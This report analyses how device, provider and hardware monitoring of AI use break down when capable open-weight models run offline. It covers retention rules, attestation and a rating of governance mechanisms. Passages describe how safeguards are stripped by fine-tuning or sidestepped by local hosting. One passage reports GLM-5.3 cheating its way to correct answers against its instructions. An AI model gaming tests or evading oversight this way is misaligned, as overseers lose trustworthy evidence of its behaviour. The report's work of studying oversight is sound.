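# The limits of device and usage monitoring for governing AI when capable models run offline

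## What monitoring means and what changes when a model runs offline

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), monitoring means gathering information about who sends requests to AI models, what they ask for, and which computers do the work. Companies that serve models over the internet already do this to enforce their rules against misuse. Researchers have proposed going further by requiring firms that rent out computing power to keep records, building reporting functions into AI chips, or keeping logs on users' devices. All of these proposals need either a third party between the user and the model or a component in the user's machine that the user cannot control. A person who runs a downloaded model on a home computer may do so without either.

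### Weights, inference and open release

A language model is, for most purposes, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers so that the model responds to text with useful text. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and fills data centres, but a small, efficient model can run on consumer hardware.

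Regulation has so far concentrated on training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari observes in *Beyond Training* (2026) that this threshold and similar ones elsewhere impose no duties on inference, the stage at which people use a model.

A developer can keep a model's weights private and let people use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from models that outsiders cannot access, through hosted apps and APIs, to downloadable weights and finally to weights, code and training data released without restrictions. Only models in the last category are clearly "open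 source". Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without their training code. For monitoring, this distinction matters much less than whether anyone outside the developer has a copy of the weights.

Once a model's weights have been released, nobody can recall them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters many casual users, but copies on private disks and other sites remain.

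Offline use means running a model on hardware the user controls, without needing to contact the developer or any other provider. Many reasons for it are ordinary, such as keeping sensitive data off other people's servers. Models that run offline can also be capable. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. But many people use open-weight models through a hosting company rather than offline, and that company can monitor its customers much as the developer of a closed model can.

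### One request to a hosted model

A website's staff might ask a model to examine their login page for security weaknesses before launch. An intruder planning a break-in could make the same request in identical words.

The request starts on the user's device. The operating system handles every keystroke, and other software with enough privileges, such as an employer's monitoring tool on a work laptop, can access them too. The request is encrypted before it leaves the device, so the internet provider that carries it can record the destination, the time and the volume of data, but cannot read the text. A computer at the far end has to decrypt the request, and a company other than the model's developer may operate that computer. OpenAI's *Your data*, a reference page for its API customers, says that the network company Cloudflare's service handles decryption for requests to OpenAI's regional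 addresses in the United States and Europe.

The company serving the model can see the most about how it is used. It knows which account sent each request and how much text was involved, and it can trace the request later. It can inspect the input, the output, the model's internal computations and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering. If something looks wrong, the company can log the exchange, filter the answer, flag the account or shut the system down. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may hold prompts, responses and automated classifier results, and by default the company keeps them for up to 30 days. How much a provider sees is partly a commercial decision. OpenAI lets approved customers exclude their content from the logs, although it still retains any image that its classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material.

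Monitoring is also possible at two levels below the provider. If the provider rents its servers, the cloud company that owns them knows who rents which machines and how heavily they run, even if it cannot read the requests. At the chip level, an operator could use readings such as power draw to infer what kind of work the chips are doing. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), lists twenty ways of using hardware for governance. Finally, the owner of the login page may notice strange traffic but cannot see the conversation that led to it.

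### The same request on the user's own computer

Once a model and the software that runs it are installed on a private machine, the model can run without an internet connection. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models locally, needs the internet only to search for models, download them and the software libraries that run them, and check for updates, according to its *Offline Operation* page. According to its *Desktop App Privacy Policy*, the company receives information about a person's use of the program only during those activities, apart from optional cloud features. Users can also load model files obtained elsewhere.

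After that, the user can disconnect from the internet. The program loads the weights into memory, the user types the question about the login page, the computer's own processor runs the model, and the answer appears on the screen. Neither the question nor the answer leaves the device.

| Possible observer | Request to a hosted model | Same request, offline |
|---|---|---|
| Company serving the model | Account, question, answer, time | Absent |
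| Cloud company | Which customer runs which machines, and how heavily | Absent |
| Network operator | Destination, time and volume of data | Nothing during use; at most the earlier download |
| Site distributing the weights | Usually not involved | The download, but no later use |
| Chip | Readings available to the data-centre operator | Readings available to the user |
| Operating system | Text on the user's device | The same text, on a system the user administers |
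| Person affected | Consequences only | Consequences only |

When a model runs offline, the company serving the model and the cloud company are no longer involved. The chip and the operating system remain, but they belong to the person being monitored, so any monitoring built on them needs that person's cooperation or has to withstand their resistance. Ansari concludes that when someone runs a model on a personal computer outside any supervised network, outsiders have no common point from which to monitor it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reach much the same view of open-weight models generally. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, they write that developers lose the customer checks, misuse monitoring and policy enforcement that an API allows.

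Many real cases fall between the two columns. If someone runs an open-weight model on a rented server, the cloud company can still monitor the server as usual. If the model runs on an office laptop, the employer may control the operating system. And if a local model probes the login page over the internet, the network operator and the site's owner can record that traffic, even though the inference behind it left no trace outside the machine.

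### Observing, verifying, blocking and identifying

People use the word "monitoring" for several jobs that can succeed or fail independently. Ansari separates producing evidence about what a system does, checking that the evidence is true, and intervening in the system's behavior. It helps to treat identifying the responsible person afterwards as a fourth job, because an investigator may need to do that when nobody was watching at the time.

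Even when a provider cooperates, observing the use of a hosted model is easier than verifying it, because a regulator who reads the provider's log has to trust that the provider kept it honestly and ran the model it named. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for governing inference and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production. The other five include all three that would prove cryptographically how an output was produced. When a model runs offline, the only direct record of use is one kept by the user's own machine, and the user is the person with a motive to falsify it.

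Blocking changes just as much when a model runs offline. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot roll back in the same way. Developers can ship filters with the weights, but users can switch the filters off. Refusals trained into the model are somewhat more durable, but further training can undo them too.

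Running a model offline weakens identification less than the other three, because some of it never depended on the provider. Without an account record that links use to a customer, an investigator has to work backwards from the harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing the origin of harmful models as a research priority, because prevention alone is not dependable once weights are public. Developers can already put distinctive patterns into the weights of individual models, but Bengio and colleagues note that making these patterns survive modification is an unsolved problem.

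### Remote attestation

Verifying what happens on a distant machine is an old problem in computer security. The standard answer is remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it is running that someone elsewhere can check. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, describes three roles. The attester is the device, the verifier assesses the device's evidence, and the relying party, such as a bank's server, uses that assessment to decide whether to deal with the device.

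The device gathers the evidence as it starts. The first measurement comes from a component that is very hard to alter, such as code in read-only memory, known as the root of trust. It measures the next program before that program runs, typically by computing a digital fingerprint of it. That program then measures the one after it, and so on up to the core of the operating system. Because each program is measured before it runs, a tampered one cannot falsify its own record. Protected hardware signs the results, and the verifier compares them with the values expected of unmodified software. The relying party then acts on the outcome; the bank, for example, might refuse the transaction.

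*RFC 9334* includes a use case in which a manufacturer sells devices containing an encrypted AI model and wants to keep the model's details secret from attackers, who may include the customer. A server releases the decryption key only to a device that passes attestation. A developer can therefore keep some control over a model running on a customer's hardware, provided the developer never published the weights in readable form.

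Online games already use attestation at large scale. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) explains that the publisher of *Call of Duty* adopted it for players' own PCs because players can manipulate checks that run only on the PC to report "all clear". Microsoft's servers now validate the result from outside. Players whose machines fail can join only a small selection of matches. Some honest players' machines also fail because of hardware or firmware faults that only the manufacturer can fix.

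Activision has leverage because it runs the matches and can turn a player away. Someone running a downloaded model offline doesn't need a server, so a failed attestation has no consequence for that person. Even online, this kind of attestation checks the state of the software, not the user's purpose, so the site's security tester and the intruder could both pass with identical machines.

### The man at the end

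Monitoring on a user's own machine faces what researchers call a man-at-the-end attacker, an adversary who owns or controls the machine on which the protection runs. Most computer security instead assumes an outside attacker who starts with little access and tries to gain more. Canavese, Regano and colleagues (2020), in *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process*, define the man-at-the-end attacker as having full control of the system, with the ability to inspect and alter the software both in storage and while it runs. The attacker can also disable the operating system's security features. The defender can then rely only on protections inside the software and on remote servers the defender controls, and offline use removes the servers.

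Researchers expect such protections to slow an adversary but not stop one, for several reasons. The owner's machine has to execute the software, so whatever the software needs is present on that machine in some form, and the owner can study it in private for as long as he likes. A single success may also be enough for everybody, since others can copy the result without repeating the work. This is known as the break-once problem. Cryptographers can conceal a program's workings with strong guarantees, but Canavese and colleagues reported that their methods slowed programs by orders of magnitude and were rarely practical. The remaining techniques, including remote attestation, aim to delay attacks and make them too expensive to be worthwhile. According to *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025), the defender succeeds when the attacker's return on investment turns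 negative.

This is a reasonable goal, but it is hard to test. The same paper contrasts software protection with cryptography, whose claims rest on precise mathematical definitions, and concludes that the strength of software protection is difficult to measure. Nobody can calculate from a design how many weeks it will resist attack. The best available evidence comes from companies' past attempts to protect their software.

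Two industries have tried for decades to control what people do on machines those people own. Digital rights management (DRM) restricts what customers can do with films, music, books and games they have paid for. Anti-cheat software detects or blocks tampering with an online game on the player's own computer. Both industries had money at stake and determined opponents, and both left public evidence, such as the date an unprotected copy appeared or the price of a cheat. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) treats attestation and DRM as different answers to the problem of ensuring that someone else's machine behaves as expected. It examines cheating in games as a very common case of people attacking software on their own machines.

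A film or single-player game that works without a connection resembles a downloaded model, whereas an online match depends on a server that can withhold service. Streaming falls in between. *Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications* (2025) gives the example of DRM-protected media players, which may get only a low-quality version on devices that do not allow full protection. Anti-cheat developers have another advantage because cheat sellers' customers generally run an unmodified copy of Windows, on which Microsoft lets approved anti-cheat software run with deeper privileges than the cheat has. Collins and colleagues nevertheless found cheats on sale for every game they studied. The owner of a computer running a local model does not have to keep Windows unmodified and can replace the operating system altogether.

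## Which models can run offline, and on what hardware

The best open-weight models of December 2026 score about as well on tests as the best public closed models did three to seven months earlier. They are far too large for a home computer, and running one offline takes a server with hardware costing tens of thousands of dollars or more. Smaller models fit on a single gaming graphics card but are weaker. The latest estimate of how much weaker dates from August 2025.

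### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He took each open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and trailed by 177 days.

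How far open-weight models lag depends on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Earlier flagships had similar lags at release, with Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and DeepSeek-R1 130. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

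The research group Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a cybersecurity-only version of the group's capability index. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). The best closed models scored 171 by October. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

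The two estimates differ mainly because they measure different abilities at different times. Epoch AI published its comparison on October 16, before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models are not always weakest at cybersecurity. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, similar in overall ability to a closed model from December 2025 and in cyber ability to one from February 2026. Those are gaps of about six months in general and four in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The average gap on Epoch AI's general index was four months in early 2026.

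All of these figures may make open-weight models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?* collected about 110 results from 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model, intentionally or not, to questions they can see.

Scores are also weak evidence of how well a model handles long pieces of work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, along with a workspace and roughly the background a new employee would get. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, but Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those. Correct answers can also be misleading if the model cheated to get them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated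 its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which the model violated its instructions.

Still, open-weight models can already do some long and dangerous tasks, which matters more for monitoring than GLM-5.3's weakness at office work. An October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, similarly found that the model could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had first announced this ability in one of its closed models five months before.

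### Where people can run these models

An open-weight model can run on a consumer device, on a server the user owns, or on a machine rented from a cloud company. Only the first two can run fully offline. A cloud company can check a customer's identity or end the service.

Renting is attractive because large models need expensive hardware, which a user may need for only a few hours. Sokhansanj (2025) observes in *Local AI Governance* that open models in data centres generally require a significant investment and a physical presence, which make oversight easier. Models on personal computers require neither, so they are harder to oversee.

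*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that serving and modifying the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that the added risk lies mostly with well-resourced actors. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and has an interest in this reassuring conclusion, but the amount of memory these models need supports it for now.

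### How much memory a model needs

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to sit in the computer's memory. The space they take follows from two numbers:

bytes needed for weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. At that precision, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 gigabytes (GB) of memory, more than any gaming card has. Users can shrink the model by rounding each parameter to fewer bits, which is called quantization. At 4 bits, the same model needs 15 GB, and a model with one trillion parameters needs 500 GB. Sokhansanj describes versions with as few as 3 bits and says quantized models lose some performance but remain adequate for typical uses.

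Nvidia's RTX 5090, a suitable consumer card, has 32 GB of memory, according to a conference site's account of a talk by Ahmad Osman (AI Engineer, 2026). Epoch AI put its price at under $2,500 in August 2025. The table below applies the formula to models released in 2026 and shows how many of these cards would be needed to hold each model's weights. Most of the sizes come from *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026). The size of Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from a Korean report on the model's cost and speed (Song, 2026).

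| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | 32 GB cards | Cost of cards at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige 4.1 3B | 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 1 | $2,500 |
| Sarvam 30B | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 | $2,500 |
| Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | 52.5 GB | 2 | $5,000 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 200 GB | 7 | $17,500 |
| Ling 2.5 1T | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 16 | $40,000 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 18 | $45,000 |
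| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 | $110,000 |

These sums are rough. They use a 2025 price and leave out the rest of the computer, as well as the working memory that holds a processed form of the conversation and grows with its length. An organisation buying a server would probably choose data-centre chips with more memory each. The smallest models in the table need no special hardware, since a 3-billion-parameter model fits on an ordinary laptop. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could afford the hardware for the leading open-weight model, but few hobbyists could.

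Cheaper hardware can hold a large model if the user accepts lower speed. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). Raschka's catalogue lists Ergo with 55 billion active parameters out of 1.1 trillion. At four bits per parameter, the machine must store 550 GB but reads only about 27.5 GB for each token. Software can therefore keep part of the model in the graphics card's memory and the rest in ordinary memory, which Sokhansanj notes is much cheaper.

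Suppose a workstation keeps all of Ergo in ordinary memory that delivers 300 GB a second. Reading the 27.5 GB needed for each token takes about 0.09 seconds, so the model can produce at most 11 tokens a second. That is fast enough for someone reading an answer. But an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps without waiting for a person, might write a million tokens before it finishes, which would take more than a day at that speed.

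Speed is a concern even in data centres. Song describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as slow, with long answers. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot sells a version that runs two to three times faster for twice the price. Someone running the model at home would have to buy more hardware to get that speed.

Agents also need tools. A disconnected computer can give an agent files to read and a place to run code, but not web search or access to remote systems. Much of the work that makes agents valuable or dangerous needs a network connection, which leaves traces outside the machine, but an agent can write software or analyse stolen documents offline.

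The published scores come from well-equipped servers. Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi K3.1 Pro by October 23, when the model was available only through Moonshot's API. A heavily compressed copy on someone's own machine may do worse.

### What fits on one consumer card

The best open-weight models are a poor guide to what most people can run at home. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card matched, on four measures, the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier.

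In Epoch AI's data, for example, an updated Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index of the time, while OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had scored 52. The Qwen3 model has about 31 billion parameters, which take up 15.5 GB at 4 bits, so it can run on a gaming card. On that index, it matched one of the strongest closed models less than eight months after that model's release. Epoch AI warned that small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

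Epoch AI's list, which runs to the end of October 2026, has no newer figure. The group has updated only its estimate for open-weight models of any size, from around three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026. That estimate is of little use for judging small models, because much of the progress among the most capable models has come from ones too large for any consumer graphics card.

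In his talk, Osman says he expects a more efficient model to match GLM-5.2 while running on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and he considers that forecast conservative. GLM-5.2 itself does not fit on the card. If CAISI was right to match GLM-5.2 with a closed model from December 2025, the forecast implies a lag of about two years for a single card, at least twice Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. One speaker's prediction is weak evidence that the gap has widened, but it does suggest that people who build with these models expect more of them than benchmarks measure.

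Small models improve partly because developers can train them on the output of large ones, a method known as distillation. In early 2025, DeepSeek used its large R1 model to train versions of Qwen and Llama that could run locally. Gains in efficiency have also helped lower the price of using hosted models. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Competition also affects hosted prices, so the cost of home hardware may not fall as fast. But a capability that requires a server today will probably fit on a desktop computer within a few years, and a policy that relies on hardware being expensive has to allow for that.

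### Safeguards in downloaded models

Further training can undo the refusals that developers build into a model, and Casper and colleagues conclude that protective techniques can only make this harder. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that, in tests led by the university and the research group FAR.AI, all 21 popular open-weight models examined could be altered to bypass their protections.

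Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one that someone else has already modified. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 online repositories of such models and tested 20 of them. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and the modified ones with substantially more. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported in May that the hosting site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

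These counts measure uploads, and one modified model can appear several times in different sizes and formats. A listing also does not show how many people run the model or why. Sokhansanj points out that refusals are often too broad and block legitimate work in education or political organising. Many users therefore have innocent reasons for wanting a model that refuses less, so downloading one is poor evidence of bad intent.

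Some open-weight models have few safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and hazardous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time. Stronger safeguards would still have the break-once problem, because anyone who removes them can share the modified model, as Tse and colleagues note.

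## Monitoring by companies that serve models over the internet

A hosted model's safeguards run on the provider's servers, where users cannot remove them. The provider can also watch for users who try to get around the safeguards, and can close their accounts. Several companies publish reports of what they have found this way. How much this monitoring achieves depends partly on what people do after they lose access, since some could run an open-weight model instead.

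### From account to ban

Monitoring begins when a customer opens an account, because the provider can then tie every later request to that account. The identity check at this stage is usually weaker than a bank's. Anthropic, for example, collects identity documents or biometric data only in certain circumstances, according to Ansari. People can also hide their location by using a VPN. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts that probably originated in China and reached ChatGPT through VPNs.

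Providers record the number of tokens in each request and response, including those the model uses for reasoning, because they charge by the token. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all do this at full commercial scale. A regulator who wanted these records would be asking for data that providers already keep for billing.

Companies check content with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic runs them on users' requests and on Claude's answers, before or after the user receives those answers. It also uses tools that summarise large numbers of conversations so that investigators can look for patterns of misuse.

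Patterns across conversations matter because a single request is often ambiguous, like the question about the login page. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Neither conversation proves much alone, but together they may point to a planned attack.

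People handle the cases that software cannot settle. Authorised Google employees can assess flagged prompts from a cloud customer and ask the customer for an explanation. Customers may lose access if they fail to fix the problem or if the abuse is severe. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators take leads from its detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. They work out what the person was doing and, if the evidence allows, who it was, and then ban the accounts.

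A ban closes an account but does not stop its owner from opening another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned after earlier enforcement.

The provider may also tell others what it found. The law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Companies have more discretion over most other misuse, and Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Sharing matters because a banned user can go to a competitor, which has no record of that person unless someone shares it.

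### How long providers keep the evidence

Investigators can connect a suspicious request to earlier ones only if someone has kept the earlier ones. The table lists the main data retention rules from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic's rules come from two documents, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Covered Models*, which deals with the company's most capable models. These rules apply to business customers and developers, and consumer apps have separate rules.

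| Service | What the provider keeps | For how long | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days by default | Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs |
| Anthropic API, most models | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged, and up to 7 years for classifier scores | Zero-retention agreements |
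| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and responses | At least 30 days by default | Temporary zero-retention option for eligible Fable customers |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts that need investigation after a classifier flags them | Up to 90 days | Customers with a Master Agreement instead of the standard online terms |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from other companies | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Some projects, if the model's developer approves |

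A longer period does not always mean closer monitoring. Google's 90-day period applies only to prompts that have already aroused suspicion, while its 30-day rule for Advanced AI covers all traffic. Advanced AI includes Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and several recent OpenAI models.

The rules also change quickly. An earlier version of Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* allowed 60 days, the figure Ansari records for Advanced AI based on documents from May 2026. The version last changed on July 30 allows 30 days.

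Short retention periods make slow investigations harder. If another company sends a tip about an API customer six weeks after the event, the prompts may be gone unless a classifier flagged them at the time. Zero retention limits monitoring further. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers examine each interaction separately, so they can miss a plan spread over several.

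Anthropic tried to close this gap by requiring 30-day retention from Fable 5 onwards. In a risk report that Axios quotes, the company expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. In August 2026, OpenAI instead previewed a system meant to detect patterns without keeping customers' content. Anthropic then announced a compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design the company worked out with more than 100 customers, many of them in regulated industries that found retention difficult.

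Both systems let customers store the logs on infrastructure they control, but the systems alert different parties to possible problems. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, automated tools analyze related interactions together and send OpenAI the type and severity of any risk, but not the underlying text. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer. Anthropic's system sends alerts to the customer, whose staff review them.

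Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank worried about stolen passwords, a rogue employee or a misbehaving AI agent. It would be a poor check on a customer that was itself misusing the model, because that customer would be reviewing the evidence. Anthropic limits this risk by choosing which customers are eligible. Its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems also still cover all traffic from customers on its temporary zero-retention option. OpenAI can withdraw a model from zero retention for a particular customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that classifiers flag.

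Providers have a reason to offer such terms, since customers with sensitive data can switch to a competitor that keeps less data or run an open-weight model themselves.

### What the companies have caught

The most detailed count comes from Anthropic, which analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared the users' actions with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* puts the total at 13,873 recorded actions, or about 17 per account. Anthropic concluded that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. It banned more than 832 accounts but analysed only those it had enough detail to study, which probably favours attackers who left a lot of evidence.

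Anthropic (2026) followed this in September with case studies of operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases covered cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the illicit distillation of Claude into other models. Only one of them, a distillation case, involved use of the Fable or Mythos models.

There are simpler explanations for that than stricter monitoring keeping criminals away from the strongest models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appear on Anthropic's list of covered models only from June 9, less than three months before the period ended, and only approved partners can use the Mythos models. Some people may also have misused Fable without being detected.

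OpenAI's case studies show more about how investigators find people. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already written about. The email address behind at least one account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

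In both cases, information from outside the service helped. Scammers have to contact their victims and hackers have to send their phishing messages, and other companies can see those steps whichever model wrote the text. An AI provider can then match this evidence to an account, but only because it keeps account records. If the scammers had written their messages with a model on their own computer, WhatsApp might still have found the scam accounts, but there would have been no AI provider to pass the lead to.

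These figures count the misuse that companies detected, so they don't show how much the companies missed. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better classifiers or more investigators, and a fall could mean that criminals had given up, left the platform or learned to avoid detection.

Outside reports could help a provider estimate how many malicious accounts it misses. If other companies reported 100 malicious accounts and the provider's own systems had already flagged 40, that would suggest it was detecting roughly 40% of accounts of that kind. Providers have the records to calculate this estimate, which would be rough because operations that others notice may be easier to detect, but more informative than a count of bans.

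### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Case studies show that monitoring sometimes works. Ansari's *Beyond Training* assesses more broadly which of twenty mechanisms for governing inference are ready for use, and against whom. Six of the mechanisms monitor use, seven verify the evidence and seven intervene. The paper's ratings draw on research papers and on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, mostly as it stood on May 22, 2026.

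Each mechanism gets one of four readiness ratings. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious one.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15, including token counts, account tracing, output filters, rate limits and off-switches |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration | 2: attestation of inference inside protected hardware, and logs of which parts of a mixture-of-experts model each request activates |
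| Requires R&D | Key components are missing and may take five to ten years | 2: cryptographic proofs that a given model produced an answer, and hardware-backed certificates for each answer |
| Speculative | The mechanism exists only as an idea | 1: energy use per request as a tool of governance |

"Currently deployable" means only that a company is running the basic technology, so a regulator may not be able to rely on the result. For instance, reports of capability tests count as deployable, although no provider signs them cryptographically and their accuracy depends on the developer's honesty.

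The paper therefore also rates each mechanism as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable against twelve kinds of adversary. These combine three levels of capability, from low to that of a state, with four roles: the developer who trains the model, the deployer who runs it, the user who sends requests, and the fine-tuner who modifies it. The next table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari considers adequate against users and deployers.

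| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Monitoring and enforcement work best against ordinary users of a provider's service, because providers designed them for that purpose. Against a state that runs its own models, seventeen mechanisms are inadequate and only three offer partial protection: hardware attestation, cryptographic signatures on a model's tool use, and rate limits. This is mainly because no platform can log, filter or limit the use of a model that the state hosts itself.

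Fine-tuning can undo safeguards that depend on the model's own behaviour. Ansari rates output filtering inadequate against fine-tuners with medium or high capability. A separate classifier on the provider's servers, account limits and suspension can still work, because the fine-tuner does not control them.

Neither the readiness ratings nor the adversary ratings have a separate row for local use. Ansari rates mechanisms as commercial providers offer them and treats consumer hardware and unsupervised open-weight models as a gap in coverage. Somebody who runs a downloaded model at home is both user and deployer, and may have very little skill. Yet most of the nine mechanisms that work against a low-capability deployer rely on the deployer using a commercial platform. A hobbyist escapes them the same way a state does, by hosting the model. Escaping API monitoring this way takes only suitable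 hardware and a download.

Cloud platforms and model marketplaces have the most options. Ten of the paper's twenty mechanisms are main levers for them, compared with seven for a national regulator, five for countries acting together and one for industry regulating itself. A platform can meter, filter or refuse any request that passes through it, but all ten mechanisms become ineffective when a model runs on the customer's own hardware.

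Ansari compares monitoring of inference with the rules against money laundering, under which banks check their customers and report suspicious payments. Those rules have grown over thirty years and apply in more than 200 jurisdictions. People evade them through cryptocurrency and informal transfers, and the system still works only because countries coordinate. The comparison makes AI monitoring look more effective than it is, because a launderer generally wants the money back in the ordinary economy, where a bank may notice it, while a person with a local model never has to return to a monitored service.

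One author assigned all of these ratings. A second person independently rated a random seven of the twenty for readiness and agreed exactly on five. The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. The unweighted kappa is 0.53, which counts as moderate. With only seven items, changing a single rating moves the weighted figure by about 0.13.

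The raters disagreed about two of the fifteen mechanisms judged deployable, signatures on tool use and the monitoring of models' written reasoning. The second rater was one step more cautious about each. Taking that rater's view would cut the number of deployable mechanisms to thirteen. This would not change the overall picture, but it shows that the count depends on the raters' judgement.

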